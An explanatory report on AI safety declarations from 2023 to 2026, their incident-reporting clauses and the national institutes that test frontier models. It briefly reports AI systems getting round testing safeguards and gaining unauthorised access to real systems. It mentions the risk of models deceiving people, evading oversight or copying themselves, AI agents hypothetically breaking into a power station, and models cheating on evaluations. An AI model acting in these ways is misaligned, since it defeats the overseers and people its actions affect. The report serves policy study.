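# International commitments on AI safety cooperation and incident monitoring: what states promised and what followed

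## The declarations, who signed them, and what kind of promise they are

Since November 2023, groups of governments have signed a series of joint declarations on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. A single general-purpose model can write, program, translate and plan. The models that governments had in mind in 2023 are well behind the frontier of 2026. The declarations are political texts that create no legal duties and carry no penalties, but in several of them governments promise to watch for harm from AI, share information when something goes wrong, and test models together.

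An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Harm monitoring means regularly collecting and studying reports of both so that officials can spot patterns and act on them. Formal definitions differ from these and from one another.

The case for cooperation is that harm from frontier AI can cross borders. The signatories of the Paris Call, the latest of the declarations, wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", in the version that appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A company may train a model in one country, run it in data centres in several others and sell access almost everywhere, so a flaw in the model is present in all those places at once. If the developer publishes the model's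 weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download a copy and no government can recall it. Harms such as computer intrusions and infectious diseases can also start on one continent and do damage on another. Computer Weekly reported that cyber security and biotechnology especially worried the signatories of the first declaration.

By September 2026 governments could cite events as well as forecasts. Leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A government whose hospitals and banks use a foreign model would want to hear about such an event quickly, but may have no power to make the developer report it. International cooperation adds little when the harm is domestic, as much AI harm is. If a city's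 faulty software denies people their benefits, for example, the victims, the operator and the regulator are all in one country.

### Who signed what

The table lists the main texts and meetings in order. Several signatory lists stayed open after publication, so the numbers of signatories are those at or shortly after release.

| Date | Text or meeting | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
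| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as an annex | 10 states and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 states and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| 11 February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI Action Summit | 58 states; the EU and the African Union Commission also signed | Did not sign | Signed |
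| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | About 90 states and international organisations | Signed | Signed |
| 2026 | G7 Evian AI meeting | The G7 is a group of seven states: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US | Member of the group | Not a member |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states, and the President of the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign |
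| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 9 states and 9 companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, and the summit's main achievement was the range of countries that took part. The United States and China signed the same declaration, and the UK government's list of signatories also includes Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse of AI and from unintended problems in controlling it.

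The Seoul summit, six months later, produced two agreements. Leaders of a small group agreed the first, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May (UK government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). According to the Australian government (2024), the group comprised ten countries and the EU, out of 28 countries at the summit. Ministers from a wider group, 27 nations according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, then agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, including the risk that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China took part in the summit but signed neither agreement.

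At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration while the United States and the United Kingdom refused, reversing the earlier line-up. The number of signatories had doubled, to 58 countries by the count in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the focus on safety had weakened. DW (2025) quoted a call for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which lists safety as one of several goals. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off and that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

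Norway and Finland started the Call for Control in September 2026, outside the summit series. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries who had joined at its launch, including two Finns and the President of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries a day later. The signatories included Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Most of the states with a large AI industry of their own were missing, including the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India.

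Three of those absentees, France, Japan and the UK, later signed the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting hosted by France and is a different text from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Sierra Leone also signed, and the other five signatory states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call for Control. Germany and Australia had not joined by 10 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

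Less demanding declarations probably attract more signatories, but the numbers in the table are weak evidence for this. About 90 signatories accepted the New Delhi text, while only around 20 states joined the Call for Control, in which leaders want mandatory testing of models before release. However, the Seoul Declaration had few signatories partly because few leaders took part in the meeting. The 2025 Paris statement was among the least demanding of these texts, yet the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Who was in office in Washington seems to have mattered at least as much as what the texts said.

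### Declaration, treaty and law

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Signing is usually only the first step. Most important treaties take effect for a state once it ratifies them (formally confirms its consent), commonly after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. A state that then breaks the treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, who can demand that it stop and repair the damage. Often, though, no court has the power to hear their complaint.

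Treaties mostly place duties on states, whereas a domestic statute places them on companies and individuals within one state's jurisdiction, and a regulator or court there can punish a breach. This difference matters for incident reporting because the developer has the logs and usually knows first that something has happened. A government can promise its partners that it will pass on reports of serious incidents, but it will receive those reports only if a law requires developers to submit them or developers choose to do so.

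A declaration has neither kind of force, but governments keep choosing declarations, partly because they are quick to arrange. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited Canada's Mark Carney to join the September initiative by text message, and Carney accepted within ten minutes, according to Støre's account in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, took about two years to negotiate, long enough for frontier models to change a good deal. It opened for signature in September 2024 and could take effect only after five signatories had ratified it.

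States also choose non-binding declarations because they can attract a broader group of signatories. A leader can sign one without asking parliament, and can accept a paragraph the government dislikes, because no one can enforce it. This makes it easier to get rivals to sign the same text, as at Bletchley. Companies can also sign alongside states, which the law of treaties does not ordinarily allow. This matters in particular for the Paris Call, which the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed but the US government did not.

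The same looseness causes problems, some of which appeared within a day. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, had three more states but did not include one of the companies, Sakana AI. In the Canadian version the signatories name transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent; in the Dutch version, and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they add verification. That difference matters because verification means checking that others have done what they promised. Treaty-making has formal procedures for settling and correcting an authoritative text, mainly because its wording can have serious consequences.

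Governments can also back out without legal consequences. The United Kingdom signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris in 2025, did not join the Call for Control at its launch, and then signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. Nothing it had signed earlier prevented the refusals. Stanciuc reported a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement, and also noted that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk.

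Duncan Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare, who work on global AI risks at a Canadian research institute, want to go further. Their paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposes a treaty with separate protocols, each on a specific problem that advanced AI raises. States did this for climate change, agreeing a convention with general duties in 1992 and adding emission targets in a protocol five years later. This approach lets states join the general treaty before they settle the harder questions left to the protocols. But states may never agree on the protocols, or the states that matter most may not join them.

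The Call for Control points the same way, although it is only a declaration. Its signatories want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such a body would need rights of access to companies or their models, and those rights would probably have to come from a treaty or a set of matching national laws. Separately, UK prime minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc.

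### How a declaration could reduce harm

A text without legal force can still have effects. Most plausibly, the text leads to an institution, the institution produces information, and the information changes behaviour.

Governments first agree on a text, and because of it they create a public body or give an existing one a new task. That body then obtains information it would not otherwise have had, by testing models, receiving incident reports or hearing from its counterparts abroad. Finally, someone with the power to act does something different because of that information. For example, an institute in one country might find that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. It could tell the developer, which adds a safeguard before release, and partner governments, which warn their electricity companies. None of these steps requires a treaty, but all of them have to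 happen for the agreement to change what people do.

The link between a declaration and the institutions that followed is the easiest to observe. In the Seoul Declaration, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, the signatories supported the creation of AI safety institutes and said they would nurture networks between them. After the summit, the Australian government announced that it would join such a network. Cause and effect are less clear in the best-known case, Britain's AI Safety Institute. The UK government launched it at the Bletchley summit and presented it as one of the event's achievements, so the declaration can hardly have caused it. The scientific report on frontier AI is a better example from the same summit, because the countries present agreed to support a specific person, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in leading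 it.

Even an institute with staff and money may learn little, because a declaration gives it no right to see a model or a company's incident records. It depends on companies that choose to cooperate, or on a domestic law that makes them. It therefore matters which states signed. Many of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither state signed either of the two texts of autumn 2026. The Paris Call partly makes up for this because some American developers made commitments in their own names, but it does not cover Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

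Information may also reach a government or developer without changing what either does. The government may lack the experts to judge a warning, or may have to keep it secret from the companies that need it. A developer may decide that a delay would cost too much. If a developer does change its behaviour, it may be responding to a new law, its customers or the embarrassment of a public failure rather than to the declaration. Before crediting a declaration with a change, one would want to trace the change back through the information and the institution to the text, and have some reason to think it would not have happened anyway. A long list of signatures is evidence only of agreement to the text.

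## What the texts ask states to do about incidents and harms

Governments can promise to monitor harm from AI in wording so loose that doing nothing would keep the promise. How much a clause really asks for depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who must act? If a request goes to "all actors", each of them can wait for the others.
2. How strong is the verb? Governments that "commit" or "agree" to do something have announced a decision. Those that "intend" or "plan" to do it have left themselves some room, and those that "recognise the value" of it have only expressed an opinion. Treaty drafters use "shall" for a legal duty and normally keep the word out of declarations for that reason.
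3. By when? Without a date, a government that has done nothing can always reply that it has not finished.
4. Who receives the information? A ministry that collects incident reports and keeps them in its own files has monitored harm, but nobody abroad can act on what it knows.
5. Who checks? A government is a poor judge of whether it has kept its own promise.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a missing answer to another. A firm commitment by leaders to report every serious incident within a day would be of little use if it named nobody to receive the reports.

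### A worked example: paragraph 2.4 of the Seoul Statement of Intent

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024) was the first of the declarations to mention incidents. In paragraph 2.4, the leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take. The list also includes sharing information about models, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves), and setting up shared technical resources.

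The paragraph begins "These steps may include", referring to the previous paragraph, in which the leaders express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Monitoring incidents is therefore something the leaders may do as part of that effort, but they don't commit to it. A government could act consistently with the statement by exchanging some test data, even if it never looked at an incident report.

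The leaders write as "we" throughout and do not assign the monitoring to any ministry or agency. The AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates, but the leaders commend them earlier in the statement for research, testing and guidance, which is different work from collecting accident reports. In aviation, many countries have one authority that certifies aircraft and a separate body that investigates crashes, partly because an authority that approved an aircraft may be slow to find fault with it.

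The statement sets no deadline for any of the steps and names no recipient for the monitoring results. A separate item on the list covers sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, which the leaders qualified with "as appropriate". An incident report arguably belongs under that item because it reveals a model's limitations, but a government could cite the qualification to withhold the report. The closest the statement comes to a compliance check is paragraph 2.5, where the leaders say they intend to "report progress" but don't specify to whom.

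The texts also do not define "AI harms" or "safety incidents". One government could count every wrongful benefits decision by a faulty program, while another counted only cases in which developers lost control of a model. Both would be monitoring incidents, but nobody could compare their totals.

The leaders wanted a reliable and reproducible body of evidence to inform policy, so some of this looseness makes sense. Researchers can work with records that are months old. If a study shows that a kind of failure recurs, an institute can add a test for it to the next round. But a hospital whose network an AI agent has entered needs to be told the same day, and paragraph 2.4 doesn't provide for that.

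The paragraph therefore requires nothing if read strictly, but that does not mean the statement had no effect. Paragraph 3 expresses, in equally weak language, a "shared ambition to develop an international network", and six months later institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched one. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) affirmed the Seoul text and described its own work as building on it. The network's membership did not exactly match the list of signatories to the Statement of Intent. Kenya became a founding member without having signed, while Germany and Italy had signed but were represented only through the Commission. Several governments already had institutes that wanted to work together, which probably mattered more than the statement's wording. Nothing in the statement suggests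 that a similar group of organisations was ready to take on incident monitoring.

### The other summit declarations

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not use the word "incident". In the nearest passage, governments "encourage all relevant actors", which seems to mean mainly developers, to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities" and the effects that may follow from them. A company could meet this request by publishing a document before anything had gone wrong, and would not have to add to it afterwards.

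The governments at Bletchley set themselves an agenda of identifying risks of shared concern and building policies in their own countries to deal with them, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise. They accepted that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. The only future date in the text is for a meeting in 2024, which took place.

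In 2023 governments wrote about risks and capabilities instead of events, probably because they were thinking about what future models might do. They described the dangers as hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do. That unpredictability is also a good reason to collect incident reports, since a test can only find a failure that someone thought to test for, and reports are one of the few ways for officials to learn about other failures.

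The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 contains nothing on incidents outside its annexed Statement of Intent, whose signatories would only "strive" to share best practices between the institutes. The next day, a wider group of ministers agreed a statement that has no clause on incidents either, which is included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). So only the smaller group made even a weak promise to monitor incidents.

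The ministers were more specific about evaluation than the leaders at Bletchley had been. They recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that were developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to share evaluation datasets through their institutes "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without steps to reduce it. These thresholds concern what a model could do, whereas a reporting threshold is the level of harm or danger at which a rule requires someone to report an incident. The ministers came close to setting a deadline, stating "the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contains no such proposals, but no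 government broke a commitment, because the ministers had stated only an ambition.

The ministers anticipated the events of 2026 well. They wrote that a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and they wanted more empirical data on models that act as agents. They did not ask for reports of near misses, which would be an obvious source of such data.

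The statement of the Paris AI Action Summit contains no promise to track incidents or test frontier models (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and undertook to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did support international monitoring of other effects of AI. They welcomed an observatory on its energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

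The British government gave the statement's thin content as one of its reasons for refusing to sign. A UK spokesperson told the Financial Times that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, as quoted in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. American officials reportedly disliked other things, including the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government may also have had unstated reasons, and refusing kept it aligned with the United States. But if its explanation is accurate, a more demanding text might have gained Britain's signature.

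The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 covers far more than frontier AI safety. Its preamble, as reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), begins with the welfare and happiness of all and the hope that humanity will share the benefits of AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles that follow as voluntary and grouped under seven pillars, called chakras. A state that endorses them can therefore leave any of them aside, including any that bear on harm. The Paris Call lists the G7's Evian meeting that year among several efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation, but does not connect it with any particular promise about incidents.

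### Shared reporting in the Call for Control

Norway, Finland and the other signatories of the Call for Control raised the issue of incidents again in September 2026. According to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, they want governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

Reporting requires more than monitoring because an official can monitor incidents alone by reading the news, but a report has to go to someone. "Shared reporting" could describe at least three arrangements. Governments might send reports to one another, which would require a secure channel and some trust. They might each collect reports at home on a common form, which would require agreed definitions. Or developers everywhere might report to one joint office, which would need staff, money and the legal right to hold confidential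 company information. The leaders did not choose between these arrangements or define "serious", so the threshold for reporting is also undecided.

The Call's signatories "call for" all governments, including those of the United States and China, to do these things, but they do not promise to go first. A prime minister who signed the Call and then set up no reporting at home would look inconsistent but would not have broken a promise.

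The Call's firmest demand is that companies accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. No companies signed, so the demand depends on legislation, which would matter most in countries whose leaders did not take part.

The leaders wrote that industry, governments and society "must act now", but they set no deadlines and named no one to check whether this happens. They want UN members to explore an international institution, which might eventually do the checking. They also want it to be able to bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". A new model's abilities would therefore trigger a meeting, but a serious accident involving an older, less capable model might not.

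The leaders also want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This request gets less attention, but it is relevant to incidents because a government with no specialists of its own might receive an excellent report about a dangerous flaw in a model and not know which of its ministries or power companies were using that model.

### Firm and soft promises in the Paris Call

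The Paris Call of November 2026 has the most detailed wording on incidents of all the declarations. Its signatories made three main commitments: to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share information through reporting and early warning systems. The detailed clauses behind these commitments vary considerably in how firm they are. This table follows the Dutch government's version of the text.

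| Subject | Who makes the promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from evaluations | All signatories | "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" in a standard format |
| Public collection of evaluation material | All signatories | agree to publish findings "while also creating a publicly accessible shared repository" |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" |
| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" |
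| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks |
| Classifying incidents and sharing information about them | All signatories | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" |
| A new mechanism for cooperation | All signatories | recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

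The promise to publish findings goes well beyond what ministers planned at Seoul, where they spoke of sharing best practices and datasets. A standard format would help readers compare results. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at each task and another gives it one, their published scores aren't comparable, and a reader may not be able to tell. But limiting publication to "non-sensitive" findings weakens the promise considerably, because whoever ran the test will presumably decide what is sensitive. If an institute discovered that a model can help someone make a virus more infectious, other governments would urgently want to know, but the institute would not publish the finding. Governments would still need a confidential way to share it.

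The shared repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model deliberately to find its weaknesses), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, but it could contain much less and still satisfy the wording. It has no assigned host and no opening date. This is still one of the easier promises to check from outside, because anyone with an internet connection can see whether a public repository exists.

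The whistleblower clause is the firmest of those that bear directly on incidents. Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks. People who use them must have reasonable grounds and should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. This could matter a great deal, since a developer's staff may know about a near miss that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

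Governments will find it easier to offer a reporting channel than to protect the people who use it. A ministry can set up a secure inbox in a few weeks, but protecting people from dismissal takes employment law, generally that of the place where they work. If an American company fired an engineer in San Francisco after the engineer wrote to an office in Paris or Ottawa, France and Canada could do little, and the engineer would have to rely on whatever protection American law already gave.

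Developers also promised, in fairly definite terms, to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and when staff use them internally. Including training and internal use matters because an incident can happen long before the public has access to a model. But the shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out downloaded copies of models with published weights. The developers acknowledged a related danger, abliteration, in which someone edits a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They made no specific promise about it, and wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation.

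The incident clause is the most detailed in the series but one of the most softly worded in the Call. It covers serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (presumably cases where people lose control of a system or nearly do), and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase includes near misses and warning signs, which no earlier declaration explicitly covered. The signatories would like to align how they classify incidents, and they list three routes for sharing information: between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. They want this work to build on existing arrangements, including those for cyber security.

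But the signatories only recognised the value of these things. For a new mechanism, they recognised only the value of exploring whether one would help and what its scope could be. If they held one meeting and decided that no mechanism was necessary, they would have done more than the sentence strictly requires. Elsewhere in the same commitment they describe the deployment of rapid alert systems as "essential", yet no signatory undertakes to deploy one.

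States have reasonable grounds for caution about incident reporting. A report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before anyone has fixed it. A company may fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit, and competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other. Governments already run channels for cyber security warnings, and a second system could confuse people about whom to call. It may well be sensible to study these problems before creating anything, but the signatories could have set a deadline for the study.

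The clause is also narrower in one respect than the one from Seoul, whose term "AI harms" could include a chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice. Such a case is not a cyber incident or, on most readings, a loss of control. It might count as a precursor signal if the harm were serious enough, but a government that did not want to share it could easily argue that the clause did not cover it.

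### Who has signed the Paris Call, and whether it lacks teeth

The latest official list, which the Dutch government posted on the morning of 10 November, names nine states and nine companies. That evening Stanciuc still reported six countries and ten companies, the numbers Canada's Prime Minister had published the day before with a note that the list was being updated. The companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

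Neither government explained why the Japanese company Sakana AI is missing from the newer Dutch list. It may have withdrawn, or the omission may be a mistake. The Canadian list's four civil society signatories (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri) are also missing from the Dutch list, but this probably means little, because that list has headings only for governments and companies.

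The French group CeSIA complained that the Call "lacks teeth", which accurately describes the text. It sets no penalties and gives no organisation the job of reviewing what signatories do. Its toughest-sounding clause commits signatories to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The clause therefore requires nothing in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any.

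The lack of shared risk limits, which Stanciuc also noted, is a separate problem. A shared limit might be an agreement that no company will release a model that substantially helps a novice trying to make a biological weapon, with an agreed test for whether a model does. Without such a limit, two developers can get the same worrying result, one can delay its model while the other releases it, and both could still claim to have followed the Call.

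French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, wrote that everyone present had made commitments in three areas: assessing the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly, sharing alerts better after serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility. On alerts, his account goes further than the text, in which the signatories only recognise the value of sharing information. Not all of the roughly 50 participants signed.

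There is still a reasonable case for the Call. Some of the companies that signed it hold information governments need, and no company had signed the earlier declarations, though many made separate pledges at Seoul. Penalties would have required a treaty or new national laws, and the signatories could not have agreed on either in an afternoon. Not all safety organisations share CeSIA's disappointment, since LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads, and SaferAI both signed. They may have judged that a weak agreement that includes OpenAI and Anthropic is a better starting point than a strong one without them.

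CeSIA seems to have the stronger argument on enforcement. For incident reporting, though, governments probably need to decide who receives reports before they add penalties. The Call does not name an office for a signatory company to contact if it discovers, for example, that its AI agents have broken into a foreign power station. Until governments choose one, a fine for failing to report would be hard to apply.

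### The Council of Europe's binding convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, answers the five questions much more firmly in its framework convention on AI. States that join "shall" adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include monitoring for adverse impacts and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state must have an effective oversight mechanism at home and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. These reports cover how the state has carried out the convention. Although the convention is legally binding, no article requires a state to notify the others of a particular incident within a set number of days. The convention also gives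 states more freedom in how they deal with private companies than in how they deal with their own authorities, and they need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A frontier developer could therefore have a serious near miss in a country that was fully complying, and the other parties might never hear about it.

### Whether the wording has hardened since 2023

The table sets out the five answers for the main clauses on incidents and evaluation in the texts quoted above.

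| Text and subject | Who must act | Verb | By when | Who receives the information | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023), monitoring of harmful capabilities | "All relevant actors", mainly developers | "Encourage" | No date | No named recipient | No one |
| Seoul Declaration (2024), safety research | Signatories | "Strive" to share best practices | No date | Institutes in other countries | No one |
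| Seoul Statement of Intent (2024), incidents | Signatories jointly | "May include" | No date | No named recipient | No one, though signatories intend to "report progress" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024), evaluation | Signatories, through their institutes | "Plan to share" | No date, except an ambition to propose risk thresholds before February 2025 | Institutes in other countries | No one |
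| Paris summit statement (2025) | No clause on incidents or frontier model testing | – | – | – | – |
| Call for Control (2026), incidents | Governments and regional organisations | "Call for" | "Now", with no date | No named recipient | No one yet; perhaps a future international institution |
| Paris Call (2026), incidents | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "Recognize the value" | No date | Governments and companies, with no named office | No one |
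| Paris Call (2026), evaluation findings | Signatories | "Agree to publish" | No date | The public | No named body, though outsiders can look |
| Council of Europe convention (2024), risks and impacts | States that have joined | "Shall" | First report within two years | Conference of the Parties | Conference of the Parties and national oversight bodies |

The wording on evaluation has become stronger, from an agenda that included metrics and testing tools in 2023 to an agreement to publish results in 2026. Incidents were absent from the texts in 2023, appeared in 2024, disappeared in 2025 and returned in 2026. By then governments had real cases to consider, which is the most likely reason for the subject's return. The 2026 clauses are much more precise about who should share what kinds of information with whom, but their verbs are not much stronger than "may include". No declaration sets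 a date for incident reporting or names an office to receive the reports.

Comparing the texts in this way can mislead, because different states signed them. Following the same states over time is fairer, and it shows a real but modest change for four of them. Canada signed every declaration in the table, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent and the Paris Call. These four governments first encouraged others to be open about their plans. A few months later they accepted that they might monitor incidents, and by November 2026 they had endorsed sharing timely information about serious incidents and precursors.

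A change is harder to see in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. China has signed none of the declarations in the table that mention incidents. The United States has signed one, the Seoul Statement of Intent, under which governments may monitor incidents.

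## The national institutes set up to carry the commitments out

Most of the governments that signed at Seoul have since given the technical work to an institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models or studies their safety. These institutes differ in form. Britain's is a large research team inside a ministry, France's is an arrangement between existing agencies, and the EU's AI Office is a regulator. Nearly all test models or develop tests. Only the EU AI Office is backed by a law that requires developers to report serious incidents to it, and most of the others have no duties related to incidents.

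### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs access to a model to test it. It can pay for access like any other customer, but only after the model is public and with the developer's safeguards on. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the testers learn that the refusal works, but not whether the model could have explained it. Institutes therefore ask developers for access before release, ideally to a version with some of the safeguards switched off. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, so the institute doesn't get a copy of the weights.

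France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time or money to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice along with contributions from other institutes. INESIA also recommends starting with light tests and testing in more depth only where those reveal something.

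To test whether a model can break into a company's network, evaluators might build an imitation network with known weaknesses, give the model tools and a goal, and count how often it gets in. The score depends a good deal on how many attempts the model has and which tools it can use. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to read the logs, because a model may reach the goal by cheating, for example by finding the answer in a file that someone forgot to remove.

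Testing a model alone may not be enough, because developers sell it in products that add search tools, filters and a memory, any of which can change what it does. Singapore's institute has written guidance on testing the entire system in conditions close to real use, and on checking how the system reached a result as well as the result.

Finally, the institute reports its findings, usually to the developer first, and may then inform ministers. On 29 November 2026 the directors of the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The public generally learns the least. Canada's institute argues that evaluators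 should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, but should withhold material such as test questions on biological weapons, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data.

Little of this equips an institute to handle an incident. In a test, the institute chooses the task and records everything. Incidents are unplanned and happen on other people's computers, so an investigator needs logs from both the developer and the victim, and someone willing to explain them. An agreement to test a model does not necessarily entitle an institute to see what the model did months later.

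### How the institutes compare

The table covers the ten members of the International Network, and the Chinese and Indian bodies outside it, as they stood in late 2026.

| Body | Started | Host and legal basis | Access to models | Task concerning incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Part of the science ministry; no statute of its own | Voluntary | None, though it investigated one in its own tests |
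| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | November 2023 | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency; direction from the commerce secretary | Voluntary | None on its task list; helps write guidance |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission; the EU's AI Act | Legal power, under conditions | Receives mandatory reports |
| Japan | February 2024 | Government IT agency | Voluntary | None; writes guidance on response |
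| Singapore | May 2024 | University research centre | Voluntary | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Government research institute; named in the AI Basic Act | Mainly voluntary | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry | Voluntary | None |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Group of existing public bodies | Voluntary | None, though one member handles cyber incidents |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry ministry | Voluntary | Monitors harms, with no duty on anyone to report |
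| Kenya | Joined the Network in 2024 | No dedicated institute when it joined | No known arrangement | None known |
| China (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | Association of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Through its members | None known |
| India | January 2025 | Government AI programme, working through universities | Voluntary | None known |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading AI companies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year. More money for testing may come from the latest Budget, which put a further £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered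 cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The AI Security Institute's funding has not come with legal powers. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke of legislation to make it a separate public body, but it is still "a research organisation within" the science ministry (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A minister could reorganise it without asking parliament, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's wording on 30 November reflected this. He "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

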